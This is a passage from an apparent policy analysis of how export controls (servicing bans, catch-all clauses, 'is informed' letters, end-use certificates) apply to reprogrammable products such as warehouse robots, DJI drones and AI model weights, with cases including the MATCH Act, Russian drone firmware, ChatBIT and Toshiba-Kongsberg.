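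Under an outcome rule, tightening a safeguard would count in a model's favour if officials judged the model by its present configuration, and might even take it off the list. Something similar happened under the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models, when controls were lifted after a classifier update. Judging a model by its present configuration works when the developer runs it on its own servers, but a customer who holds the weights can decline the update, or accept it and keep the old copy.

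### Servicing as leverage over machines already sold

Customers still depend on the maker of a machine that needs regular service. Chip factories use lithography machines to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the dominant supplier is the Dutch company ASML. According to TrendForce's *USMCA enters annual review*, these and other chipmaking tools need regular calibration, software updates, replacement parts and visits from engineers after installation. A government that controls this work has some influence over machines that have already been exported.

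Chiu (2026), in *Washington’s Overlooked Leverage Over China’s Chip Ambitions*, cites a count of 343 deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines for advanced chipmaking in China. In April 2026 members of Congress introduced the MATCH Act, which would restrict both sales and servicing. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) defines servicing to include calibration, repair, training, troubleshooting and "updating software or firmware", whether in person or remotely. The U.S. House of Representatives' *MATCH Act* (2026) uses the same definition, but would expire after five years.

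Under the bills, American officials would first ask allied suppliers, chiefly the Netherlands and Japan, to adopt equivalent controls. If an ally had not done so within 150 days, extendable once by up to 90 days, the United States would apply its own controls to that country's equipment. Servicing at covered Chinese factories would need an American licence, which officials would have a policy of denying. This is nearly the opposite of the bug-fix exception. Even a correction that adds nothing to a machine's abilities would need a licence, because the purpose is to let the machine deteriorate.

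*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December 2026 to attach the MATCH Act to the annual defence bill. Congressional leaders had already agreed, but Congress had not yet passed the bill. Faisal also reports that negotiators had softened the servicing rules, a concession to opponents. Companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted tools in China, but would not face an outright ban. The value of this concession depends on how often officials grant permission.

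In November, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that the Dutch government had told Politico the act's reach over ASML's sales was unacceptable between partners. Whether the policy would work is also disputed. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, says ending service could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, says the factories would carry on. In remarks reported by 王 (2026) in *光刻机巨头：就算我们切断维护服务，中国晶圆厂仍能正常运转*, he predicted that someone else would service the machines under another brand as soon as ASML left. ASML would then no longer know the machines' condition or have "control" over them. He added that this had already happened to some of ASML's peers' equipment, and that the factories using it were still running.

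Both sides have a stake in the outcome. ASML expects China to provide about 20 per cent of its sales in 2026, according to *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive* (Zhang, 2026). Fouquet's example is still relevant, but a factory can keep running while producing fewer good chips. TrendForce expects Chinese factories to stockpile parts and try other service companies, which may struggle to replace the original maker's precision components, proprietary software and process settings. A ban therefore seems likely to reduce output gradually, and by less than its supporters hope.

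The longer-term effect is harder to predict. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, said the act would speed up China's development of competing machines. Chiu thinks continued servicing is what speeds it up, and argues that existing American rules give officials a way to respond.

Model weights give a supplier much less leverage of this kind. They don't wear out or drift out of calibration, and a copy that works today will work just as well in ten years on suitable hardware. If a developer withholds updates, the customer loses only the improvements, and may be able to get those from a competitor. A robot is somewhere in between, since its motors and sensors will eventually need parts.

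### Drone firmware from outside the supply chain

Software updates can also come from someone other than the supplier. Both armies in Ukraine have heavily used small civilian drones from the Chinese company DJI and changed their software. In the war's first year, Ukrainian forces worried about AeroScope, a DJI receiver that picks up the positions of a drone and its operator from signals the drone broadcasts. Russian forces could use it to direct artillery at the operator. C4ISRNET's *How Ukraine learned to cloak its drones from Russian surveillance* (2022) describes altered software that hid this information, and says DJI tried to stop the practice.

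On the Russian side, volunteers developed "1001", a replacement for a drone's firmware, the built-in software that controls its basic operation. It conceals the drone and makes it more resistant to false GPS signals, according to SC Media's *Cyberattack compromises Russian war drone firmware developer*, which reports that almost 200,000 drones carried it by March 2025. An analysis on a Tufts University site estimates that the volunteers' system was converting about 560 drones a day that spring. In August 2024 the developers claimed to have more than 400 service points, most of them in the war zone, according to DroneXL (2024), which was somewhat sceptical about the military effect. These figures all seem to depend on Russian accounts, so they are better as a guide to the scale than as exact counts. CTC Sentinel (2025), a journal published at West Point, independently says the modification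 is happening "on an industrial scale".

The update rules don't fit military firmware that Russian developers write for DJI's civilian drones. DJI did not write the firmware, so it has no reason to ask for permission to send it. The developers can install it on drones already in Russia, so no file has to cross a border when a civilian drone gains a military use. Some legal systems regulate a change of end use separately, but a Russian volunteer is unlikely to apply for a licence.

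The Wassenaar condition about the owner's consent doesn't help either, because it protects owners from outsiders who would tamper with their machines, and here the owner wants the new firmware.

DJI can release updates that make modification harder, but the developers have kept up. DroneXL reported that they had added support for the latest official firmware on several Mavic models. A cyberattack in July 2025 was more disruptive. The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones* reports that unidentified hackers broke into the servers that distribute 1001, put false messages on operators' terminals and disabled the system. The developers said the firmware itself was unharmed. The Tufts analysis estimated that the pause could delay 500 to 560 conversions a day, but noted that other modified firmware was available.

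This third-party module had a weak point in the servers and terminals through which people obtained it, but a licensing office could not have reached them. The module also matters less for one common military use than one might expect from the numbers. According to CTC Sentinel, the typical Mavic that drops grenades is an unmodified drone with a 3D-printed harness strapped to it, and perfect control of the drone's software would not have prevented that.

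### Approving changes before anyone makes them

For updates that do come from the supplier, American medical-device regulation offers a possible alternative to judging each release separately. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve or clear many devices before sale, and a significant change normally requires another submission. That requirement is awkward for an AI device, such as a program that looks for tumours in scans, because its maker may want to retrain it regularly.

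The FDA lets manufacturers submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. Under its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the agency reviews the plan as part of that application. The plan contains a description of the planned modifications, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without asking permission each time. Some modifications still require a new submission (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025).

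An export licence could probably do something similar, since BIS can already attach terms to one. The licence for the warehouse robots might permit releases that teach them new shelf layouts or make them grasp boxes up to 20 per cent faster. It would specify the tests the company must run before each release and the records it must keep. A release that let the robots navigate outdoors or follow people would require a new application. The company could fix and improve its product at a normal pace, and officials would see sensitive changes before customers received them.

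The analogy is weaker when it comes to testing. A manufacturer can show the FDA that a retrained program still finds tumours in the patients it is meant for. BIS would also have to consider what a hostile buyer could do with the product, which the manufacturer's ordinary tests would not measure. The plan would bind only the manufacturer, so the logistics firm could still fine-tune the robots to handle artillery shells or install someone else's patrol module.

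A general-purpose AI model presents another difficulty, because its developer often cannot predict which abilities the next round of training will improve. A useful plan would have to limit what the updated model can do. For example, BIS could approve a year of updates on condition that the developer tests each one for help with chemical weapons and withholds any that scores above an agreed ceiling. That seems workable for a model on the developer's own servers, where the developer can also withdraw a release if the test missed something. If customers hold the weights, the developer can still test its own updates, but the plan would not control any further training the customers do.

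## Catch-all clauses for products on no list

Catch-all clauses require a licence for items on no control list because of their use or user. A customer who retrains a robot or fine-tunes a model can therefore break export law even if the product is unlisted. These clauses seem well suited to reprogrammable products because they apply regardless of what the product could do when it was sold. But they work only if someone knows about the forbidden use and officials can enforce the rules against that person.

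### Furnaces for artificial limbs

In 1990 Iraq ordered four industrial furnaces from the United States, supposedly to make artificial limbs for war victims. The Wisconsin Project, a group that tracks weapons proliferation, said in its testimony *Weak U.S. Export Controls Contribute to Iraqi WMD Efforts* that the furnaces far exceeded what that purpose required. American officials thought they would have given Iraq a "Cadillac" production line for atomic bomb and missile parts. The furnaces were already in crates when the White House stopped the shipment. It had to intervene directly because COCOM, the Western allies' export committee, had dropped its controls on thirty categories of equipment on 1 July.

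The United States had a catch-all for nuclear uses from the early 1980s, according to *“Catch All” Controls* (Nilsson, 2000). But around the time of the Gulf War, American officials discovered that Iraq had also used low-level dual-use items to make missiles and chemical and biological weapons. Meanwhile, the control list was shrinking as the Cold War ended. Nilsson, then a Commerce Department official, says the department processed 175,000 individual licences in 1980 and fewer than 13,000 in 1999. By then, more than 95 per cent of American exports matched no entry on the list.

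President Bush's administration announced a broader set of catch-alls, the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, on 13 December 1990. In the same announcement, it approved the export of supercomputers to Brazil and India and promised safeguards to keep the machines in peaceful civilian use. The Wisconsin Project's *Sensitive U.S. Exports to WMD Procurement Agents in Iraq* questioned these safeguards because the Brazilian machine was going to an aircraft company with a history of helping Iraq develop missiles. A supercomputer used to model an airliner's wing can later model a warhead, so officials were already relying on promises about what a buyer would run.

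The regulations followed in March 1991. They covered American exporters and citizens who "know or are informed" that their efforts will assist a foreign missile, chemical or biological weapons programme (White House, 1991). The American rules are still based on those two triggers, knowledge and government notice.

### What the American clauses cover

The American catch-alls are in part 744 of the EAR. That part, reproduced in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024), requires a licence to send any item subject to the EAR to most countries if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it, directly or indirectly, to develop or make a nuclear explosive. Parallel clauses cover chemical and biological weapons, missiles and drones.

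The missile clause applies to operating and repairing a drone as well as building one. If a drone can fly at least 300 km and its user is in a country on BIS's list of missile concerns, even an ordinary route-planning program may need a licence. An exporter also needs a licence if it knows the program is for a drone in one of those countries but can't find out the drone's range. No licence exceptions apply.

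The catch-all clauses on ordinary military use don't cover every item or every country. For Russia and Belarus, they cover every item subject to the EAR. For China and a few other countries, BIS applies them only to items on a supplementary list. Suppose the logistics firm with the fifty warehouse robots teaches them to handle artillery shells for its country's defence ministry. In Russia, that use would need an American licence. In China, it would need one only if the robot were on the supplementary list or some other clause applied. In most other countries, the military-use clause wouldn't apply.

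A separate clause on military intelligence covers every item under the EAR. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines a military-intelligence end user as an intelligence or reconnaissance organisation of the armed services or national guard, such as Russia's GRU or the Intelligence Bureau of China's Joint Staff Department. BIS reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. The definition of military-intelligence *use* covers only work on weapons and other military items, so a model that summarises reports would not meet it. But supplying that model to the GRU would still need a licence because the GRU is a military-intelligence end user.

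The Entity List avoids most of these questions by naming organisations. In September 2025 BIS extended it to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended the change. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (BIS, 2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, suppliers do not need to treat an unlisted subsidiary as listed merely because of its owner, although they may still have reason to suspect that the goods are for the parent.

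### The European and Chinese versions

Article 4 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/821* covers unlisted items for weapons of mass destruction, for military use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts of illegally exported weapons. It defines military use mainly as building an item into a weapon or using equipment to develop, produce or maintain weapons. A robot that assembles shells in a factory would probably count as production equipment, but one that stacks finished shells in a depot probably would not.

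Article 5 of the EU Dual-Use Regulation, added in 2021, covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be intended for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. The European Commission had first proposed a list of such items, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Revised EU Dual-Use Regulation to Enter into Force*. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, explains that governments did not want to list tools with real civilian uses because they feared disrupting legitimate trade in cybersecurity products. A catch-all lets governments block the sale of a tool to a secret police force without requiring a license each time it is sold to a bank.

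But Article 5 still applies only to items specially designed for covert surveillance. A general-purpose language model would not qualify, even if a police force used it to search intercepted messages for dissidents. An adapter trained for that purpose might qualify.

Article 9 lets a member state control unlisted items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control advanced chipmaking machines. Article 10 lets other member states use such a national list. For example, if German officials told a German exporter that an item on the Dutch list might be for a use of concern, the exporter would need a licence.

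China's clause for civilian drones is wider in one respect, because it covers "military purposes" without limiting them to weapons production or particular countries. In July 2024 the Commerce Ministry added some drone components, including infrared equipment and targeting lasers, to its control list and removed temporary restrictions on some complete drones (Fortune, 2024). It also banned exports of any unlisted civilian drone for weapons of mass destruction, terrorism or military purposes, as translated in WorldECR's *China imposes new export controls on ‘dual-use’ parts* (2024). The ban does not depend on the drone's software, so replacing the firmware after delivery would not make a forbidden sale lawful.

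The clause does not seem to have cut off the supply to Russia. Russian volunteers were still converting large numbers of drones to military firmware the following spring. Some of those drones may have left China before the ban, or reached Russia through buyers in other countries whose plans the exporter did not know.

### How much an exporter has to know

The three systems differ in what triggers a clause and in what happens next.

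| Clause | Trigger | Result |
|---|---|---|
| American catch-alls | Knowledge, including awareness of a high probability, or notice from BIS | The exporter needs a licence |
| EU Article 4 | Notice from the national authority | The exporter needs a licence |
| EU Article 4 | The exporter is aware of the use | The exporter must tell the authority, which decides whether to require a licence |
| EU Article 5 | Notice, or awareness from the exporter's own due diligence | As under Article 4 |
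| China's drone clause | The exporter knows or should know | The export is forbidden |

The American definition of knowledge includes "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen, according to BIS. Officials can infer this awareness if a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning others. Compliance & Enforcement, a New York University law blog, notes that the EAR has used this standard since 1996. An exporter therefore can't avoid the knowledge standard by telling its sales staff not to ask questions.

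But exporters don't have to investigate every customer. Under BIS guidance, they may rely on what a customer tells them unless they come across a red flag, such as a small bakery ordering several sophisticated lasers. An exporter that sees a red flag must inquire. If it finds no good explanation and ships anyway, BIS may treat it as having known.

Suppose the logistics firm asks the robot company for grippers that fit heavy metal cylinders and refuses to describe the cylinders. The robot company now has a red flag. If the firm had bought the grippers elsewhere and said nothing, the robot company would have had no duty to inquire.

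One of BIS's red flags comes close to describing retargeting. It arises when a customer asks a company to service or upgrade an item that a third party has altered after export "for a more advanced end use", if that use would normally need a licence. The flag applies to any item, unlike several neighbouring ones that concern chip factories. If a technician finds unfamiliar software on a robot, the manufacturer could therefore have to resolve the red flag before doing more work. The flag is much less useful for a downloaded model, because its owner may never ask the developer for anything.

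Article 4 lets European governments pass national laws that require a licence when an exporter merely has grounds for suspicion. The basic European standard is awareness, which is harder for officials to meet than China's "should know". A European exporter that is aware can report what it has learned and let the authority decide, whereas an American exporter has to decide for itself whether it knows enough to need a licence.

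### The "is informed" letter

Nilsson recalls that American exporters complained from the start that they didn't know which users and uses worried the government, so officials created a way to tell them. In an "is informed" letter, BIS notifies one company that a particular export now needs a licence.

BIS must find an "unacceptable risk" that someone will use an item for a forbidden purpose, or divert it to one, before notifying a company that the item needs a licence. It does not have to show that the exporter knew about the risk. For nuclear and missile uses, only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give or direct the notice. The notice can be oral, but a written version must follow within two working days. Under BIS's *Conforming Changes to Certain End-User/End-Use Based Controls in the EAR* (2008), the company must halt even a shipment already on its way until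 it obtains a licence. A company that has received no notice is still responsible for what it knows.

Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) says the Commerce Department has used these letters fairly regularly against exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The department does not publish the letters, but companies sometimes have to tell their shareholders about them. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. BIS added chips of that class to the control list that October.

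The government can use a letter to require a licence for a product that the published thresholds don't cover, as it did with Nvidia's H20. Nvidia had designed this chip for China to fall just below the performance thresholds. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence anyway, because of the risk that a buyer would use it in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia recorded a charge of $4.5 billion for unsold stock and purchase commitments. By July, with the chip and the thresholds unchanged, the government had told the company that it would grant licences.

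BIS could use a letter in much the same way for software updates, informing the robot company that every new release for one customer needs a licence, even if the releases match no entry on the list. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models was probably an "is informed" letter, although it covered far more people than the usual letter about a Chinese customer. A letter is less useful if a competitor that hasn't received one can supply the same thing, or if the product has already left the company's control.

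### Testing catch-alls on retargeted products

The argument for using catch-all clauses on reprogrammable products has three premises: someone performs an act that export law regulates, that person is subject to the law, and the person knows of a use that the clauses forbid or the government has given notice of it. If all three are true, the product needs a licence even if it is on no control list.

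The argument works best for supplier updates. The robot company is clearly exporting and subject to American law, so the difficulty is whether it knows how the customer will use the update. Its engineers know that the release lets a robot follow a vehicle across rough ground, but they may not know that a customer plans to use it in a military supply column. The fact that this ability would suit an army doesn't prove that the customer works for one. If BIS has better information about the customer, it can inform the company by letter.

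The developer of a third-party module may fail all three tests. The foreigner who posted the fence-patrol module may have exported nothing under the EAR, may not be subject to American law, and may not know who has downloaded the file. The logistics firm may be the one performing the regulated act when it installs the module.

US controls apply more easily to an American developer. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* explains that Americans can need a licence to assist weapons programmes or certain foreign military intelligence services, even when no item subject to the EAR is involved. This rule could cover an American who writes a custom module for the GRU. It would be hard to apply to someone who posts a module publicly and never learns who uses it. It also doesn't cover guarding an ordinary army depot.

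### When a new use counts as a transfer

The logistics firm that fine-tunes its robots to handle shells plainly knows it is changing their use. Under BIS's *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), a change in end use counts as an in-country transfer even if the end user stays the same. The firm could therefore make a transfer by loading new weights onto a robot, even if the robot never moves.

The definition's only exception is for some transfers of software and technology among Americans abroad. Part 744 applies its main catch-alls to in-country transfers as well as exports. If the firm were in Russia and the robots were still subject to the EAR, under the text it would need a licence before using them for the army, regardless of how the seller originally classified them.

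The definition sets no minimum size for a change. Moving a robot from unloading lorries to stacking shelves is arguably a change of use, but it would not matter for an unlisted robot because neither use needs a licence. It could matter if the robot had been exported under a licence for one stated purpose, such as "warehouse work". BIS would then have to decide whether that purpose covers both jobs, and the buyer would want to know before retraining the robot.

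The definition alone would not be enough for enforcement. Officials would need a record of the original use to show that it had changed. They would also need to find out about the change, perhaps from the robots' usage data, a service request, an inspection or an informant. They would then have to show that the firm knew about the forbidden use when it made the change. The best evidence would probably be the firm's training recordings and the dates of its software files, which the firm itself holds.

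Punishing the firm would also be hard. Its own government is unlikely to help if the customer is the defence ministry. BIS could put the firm on the Entity List, which would require the seller to get a licence before sending more updates or spare parts. Like a ban on servicing, this would hurt a robot owner far more than a firm that has only a copy of a model's weights.

Miller & Chevalier report that BIS received $44 million more for enforcement for 2026, which it has started using to hire agents and overseas officers, and that a request for another $215 million would more than double the enforcement team. Even so, BIS could not inspect the software on every exported machine, and would probably have to concentrate on a few customers or rely on tips.

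The November 2026 rule on data centres shows how officials can make a change of use easier to police. It requires a licence if a data centre with advanced American chips starts supplying significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires the owner, the operator or whoever else makes the transfer to obtain the licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this duty applies even if the holder of the chips took no part in the original sale.

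Suppose a data centre operator rents 500 of its 2,000 H100 chips to a Chinese company. Each chip has a total processing performance of 15,832, so the customer's total is 7,916,000, below the threshold of 12,000,000. Six months later the customer rents another 300 chips, which raises its total to 12,665,600. The operator now needs a licence, although it has not moved, sold or modified any chips.

This is much easier to enforce than a rule about robots and artillery shells. The operator already measures what it rents out so that it can bill customers. Officials need to know where the customer has its headquarters, but not what it intends to do. The operator also has a reason to comply, because it will want more American chips. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

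### The May 2025 guidance on training models

Before this rule, BIS had tried to cover much of the same activity with its existing catch-alls. Its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) warned that training AI models for parties headquartered in Macau or in arms-embargoed countries, including China, may require a licence if someone knows the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence.

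The statement applies this test to companies that sell advanced chips to a cloud provider knowing that the provider will train such a model. The test also applies to chips a provider already has, because using them for that training can be an in-country transfer. It also covers Americans who support the training in other ways, such as under a service contract.

The knowledge test is hard to apply to a general-purpose model. When a cloud provider starts a training run, the model doesn't exist yet, and the customer may not have decided what to do with it. The model could later answer shoppers' questions or sort intelligence reports. The provider may know that its customer is Chinese without knowing of any military plan.

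Miller & Chevalier thought BIS might use the statement to close this gap. The statement puts providers on notice that Chinese customers may be training models for military purposes, so BIS could argue in some cases that a provider must have known. BIS also says in the statement that it may add foreign companies to the Entity List for training models that could support military intelligence, even if the companies have broken no rule.

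BIS does not appear to have brought a public case on this basis. The main enforcement actions in Miller & Chevalier's review, which runs to June 2026, concern chip-design software, chipmaking machines, and sensors and automotive software for Huawei. Providers may have turned customers away because of the warning, but there would be little public record of that. Another problem was the long-standing position on renting computing power. Data centres could generally offer remote access to customers in places where the chips themselves would need a licence, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. BIS's choice of a numerical threshold in November suggests that it wanted a test that did not depend on predicting how a model would be used.

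### ChatBIT

ChatBIT, the best-known military adaptation of an open-weight model, is now mainly of historical interest. Six Chinese researchers described it in a June 2024 paper, which Reuters reported on that November. They came from three institutions, two of them under the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body. They fine-tuned an early version of Meta's Llama with 13 billion parameters, or weights, and intended ChatBIT for gathering and processing intelligence and for supporting operational decisions.

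ChatBIT was probably not a powerful military system. The researchers reportedly trained it on about 100,000 records of military dialogue, which is a small amount. They reportedly found that it outperformed some other models that were roughly 90 per cent as capable as GPT-4, but they did not explain how they had measured this. There was also no confirmation that the army had put ChatBIT into service. Chinese companies have since released strong open-weight models, so a similar team would no longer need an American one.

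Catch-all clauses are still hard to apply to this case. The researchers knew about the military use, which was the purpose of their project. Meta did not know about the researchers when it released the weights, and probably could not have picked them out among everyone who downloaded a copy. Meta could have expected that some army would eventually try the model, but that general expectation is a weak basis for saying it knew about this particular use.

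If Meta's release counted as publication, the researchers' fine-tuning was not regulated, even if its purpose was clearly military. Turning a general-purpose model into a military one inside China looks like an in-country transfer, but a transfer needs a licence only if the item is subject to the EAR, and published software and technology generally are not.

If Meta had instead sent the weights to one Chinese customer under a contract, and that customer had passed them to the Academy, the weights would have remained subject to the EAR, and the customer might have needed a licence. Officials would still have had to discover the project. They learned about ChatBIT's origins easily because the researchers published a paper, which a more secretive team would not have done.

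Meta's terms of use prohibited military applications, and the company said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised. Meta could therefore complain of a breach of contract, but it had no practical way to take the weights back.

### The objection that catch-alls are vague

Catch-all clauses are harder for exporters to apply than lists, because a company can compare a chip with a performance threshold but can't look up whether a customer will put it to a forbidden use later. Nilsson defended the clauses but conceded that the knowledge standard made them "challenging for exporters" and had at times burdened both government and industry. Vague rules can also lead a cautious company to refuse harmless customers, especially small ones that are expensive to check.

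Supporters reply that lists lag behind technology. For example, the White House had to stop the Iraqi furnaces soon after the allies had removed such equipment from their controls. Wassenaar's members can't write an entry for a robot skill that nobody has invented yet. Even an up-to-date list would have trouble with a product that is harmless in almost every customer's hands, because listing it would burden all of those customers in order to stop a few, as SIPRI argues about surveillance tools.

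This is a good reason to have catch-alls, but it doesn't justify leaving exporters to guess. BIS can reduce the uncertainty by sending a letter when it learns of a risk, then publishing a rule once it understands the risk well enough to define it. It did roughly this with Nvidia's chips in 2022, when the public rule came about six weeks after the company disclosed its letter. The delay mattered less for chips because Nvidia still had to ship each one. If a developer has already released a model's weights, BIS can't recall the copies by sending a letter six weeks later.

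## End-use certificates and checks after delivery

Catch-all clauses depend on somebody knowing what a buyer is doing, and the usual way to find out is to ask the buyer for an end-use certificate. This is a signed statement of what the buyer will use an item for, where, and who will use it. If the product is reprogrammable, the buyer is also making a promise about software that may not exist yet. Officials sometimes visit buyers to check compliance, but these visits cover only a tiny share of exports.

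### What the buyer signs

The American version of the end-use certificate is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser (the consignee receives the goods). Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*, the buyer describes its business and how long it has dealt with the exporter. It also declares whether it will use the item as factory equipment, build it into another product, resell it, re-export it or do something else, which it must describe fully. If it doesn't know something, it must say so.

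The buyer also promises to "promptly send a replacement statement" if the facts or its intentions change materially. This promise has no end date, so it suits products that change after sale. If the logistics firm had signed such a statement for its fifty robots, it would have to send the exporter a new one as soon as it decided to train them to handle artillery shells. But the replacement goes to the exporter, not to BIS, and a firm that wants to hide its new plans won't send it.

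The eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* requires the signer to have personal knowledge of the facts and the authority to control how the organisation uses the item. An outside agent can't sign for the organisation. A false statement can lead to a fine, prison or a ban on taking part in American exports. For a signer abroad, the ban is usually the most realistic threat. The statement doesn't protect an exporter that has ignored a red flag.

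Most buyers never sign an end-use certificate. BIS generally requires one only with licence applications for certain major military equipment going to countries other than China, although it can ask for one in other cases. The seller of an unlisted warehouse robot would have to request a certificate on its own initiative.

For many licensed exports to China, BIS requires a document from the Chinese government. The *Code of Federal Regulations* requires an official of China's Ministry of Commerce to sign it and add the ministry's seal. It states the end user, the end use, and the quantity and value of the goods. The Chinese government thus vouches for the stated end use, which helps unless that government wants the item for its own military.

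### Licence conditions and approved buyers

An end-use certificate does not authorise anything by itself, so a buyer that has declared a plan to re-export an item still needs separate approval from BIS. BIS can strengthen the buyer's promise by adding conditions to the licence. For the robots, it could require the logistics firm to log every program it installs, ask BIS before adding a skill module, and admit inspectors.

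A buyer that wants regular supplies can apply to become a validated end user, which lets suppliers ship it eligible items without a licence for each order. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Authorization Validated End-User (VEU)* offers a general version for companies in China and India, and another for data centres in most places where advanced chips need a licence, except countries under an American arms embargo. Officials consider the applicant's compliance record, its plans for new technology and its ability to prevent misuse of its computing power. The applicant must agree to on-site reviews by American officials and report any material change.

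An approved data centre also reports to BIS twice a year on its inventory, how it is using its computing power, who its customers are, and what they use that power for. This is the closest the EAR comes to monitoring a changing use, but the operator may know little about a customer's work beyond what the customer has told it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can withdraw the status. In September 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*, it revoked the authorisations of Korean- and Taiwanese-owned chip factories in China. Their suppliers now need licences, but the machines already in the factories stayed there.

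### Toshiba and Kongsberg

In a well-known failure of end-use paperwork, two companies from allied countries used false descriptions in the early 1980s to sell the Soviet Union equipment for cutting submarine propellers. It was also an early case involving a programmable product, a controller that one of the companies sold in permitted and forbidden versions under the same name.

*Stille propell i storpolitisk storm*, a Norwegian study (Wicken, 1988), dates the first approach to autumn 1979, when Tekmashimport, a Soviet purchasing agency, asked Wako Koeki, a small Japanese trading firm, to find a supplier of automatic milling machines. Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the electronics group Toshiba, agreed to sell four for about $17 million. Each was two storeys high and could cut a propeller up to 11 metres across. The Soviet buyers insisted that the controllers come from Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk,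 a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, and that both companies supply better equipment than the rules allowed. Kongsberg signed its contract, worth about $2 million, in April 1981.

An axis is one direction in which a machine tool can slide or turn. To shape a twisted propeller blade accurately, a controller has to coordinate several axes at once. The COCOM rules allowed companies to export two-axis controllers to the Soviet bloc, or three-axis controllers with special permission, but the machines Toshiba sold used nine axes at once. The rules also required the controller's functions to be fixed in its circuits, which ruled out programmable computers.

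Toshiba Machine told Japan's trade ministry that it was exporting the TDP 70/110, a two-axis model different from the one it shipped, and said it would be used to improve an electric power utility in Leningrad. Kongsberg declared its NC2000, a controller it had developed for Eastern Europe, as a two-axis unit, but delivered a version that could coordinate nine axes. According to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014), Kongsberg labelled the equipment as spare parts. All the equipment went to the Baltic shipyard in Leningrad. Customs officers in both countries worked mainly from documents and had no practical way to test such equipment.

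Kongsberg's paperwork had another weakness that would be just as serious for a product with regular software updates. In August 1977 the company gave the Norwegian trade ministry a product list that described the new NC2000 as outside the embargo. Its later applications referred to this list without giving the number of axes. Officials were therefore approving the product by name, although its capabilities varied from one order to the next.

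Norwegian police later examined 141 controllers that Kongsberg had sold to the Soviet Union and concluded that 112 had been sold in breach of the rules. Wicken thinks most of these mattered little, because they were three-axis units that Norway would normally have licensed if the company had asked. In one order, Kongsberg supplied four-axis control for a three-axis machine, apparently because it had reused old software. But 17 units improved Soviet manufacturing beyond what COCOM accepted, and 14 of those could coordinate five or nine axes. The other three went to Volgodonsk with a "repair shop". Police thought the shop had probably let Soviet engineers upgrade permitted controllers into programmable ones, but they couldn't prove it.

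After delivery, engineers who understood the machines travelled to Leningrad to install them and train the staff, but they worked for the sellers, which had lied about the equipment. Toshiba Machine sold the shipyard four more propeller machines, with five axes, under a 1983 contract and described them as drilling machines.

No routine check uncovered the sales. A dismissed Wako Koeki manager wrote to COCOM in December 1985, allegedly after failing to get paid for his silence. Wrubel (1989), in *The Toshiba-Kongsberg Incident*, notes that Pentagon officials said instead that a series of clues led them to the companies. Both accounts may be partly true. A CIA officer's article, *The Toshiba Case* (1990), records that the United States first raised the matter with Japan in 1986 and that Japan denied the allegations. When an American official tried again that December, Japan rejected the complaint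 using information from Toshiba itself. Norway began a serious investigation in early 1987, and Japan admitted the violation that summer.

A Japanese court fined Toshiba Machine 2 million yen, or roughly $16,000, and gave two executives suspended sentences. A one-year ban on exports to communist countries cost the company far more, over $100 million by King's College London's estimate. The chairman and president of the parent company resigned, and Norway closed Kongsberg's trading company. Congress imposed sanctions on the companies in August 1988, over the Reagan administration's objections. President Reagan had argued in a 1987 statement that the real problem was weak national control systems (Reagan Library, 1987).

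Japan and Norway both strengthened their export control systems. Japan raised the maximum prison term from three years to five and planned to more than double its staff of 34 inspectors. Norway proposed to introduce random checks inside companies and extend the time limit for prosecutions from two years to ten. Nearly three years later, the National Academies judged that Japan seemed committed to much stricter enforcement.

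The harm to Western navies is harder to establish. One Pentagon official thought the Soviet Union had gained seven to ten years in propeller development, and that the United States would need to spend $25 billion to $30 billion to catch up. King's College London gives a range of alleged costs from $1 billion to $100 billion, which suggests that nobody knew. Toshiba's machines were probably a real improvement, but the Baltic shipyard could already cut propellers on advanced Western equipment. It had received five-axis equipment in the mid-1970s through a French company using Kongsberg controllers, when it was unclear whether COCOM's rules covered it.

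### How many buyers officials visit

In a post-shipment check, an official visits the buyer, looks for the exported item and tries to confirm that the buyer is using it as intended. A favourable rating means the official found full compliance. An unfavourable rating means the official found signs of a violation, such as a missing item or a forbidden use. If the buyer refuses access or the official can't find the item, the rating is "unverified".

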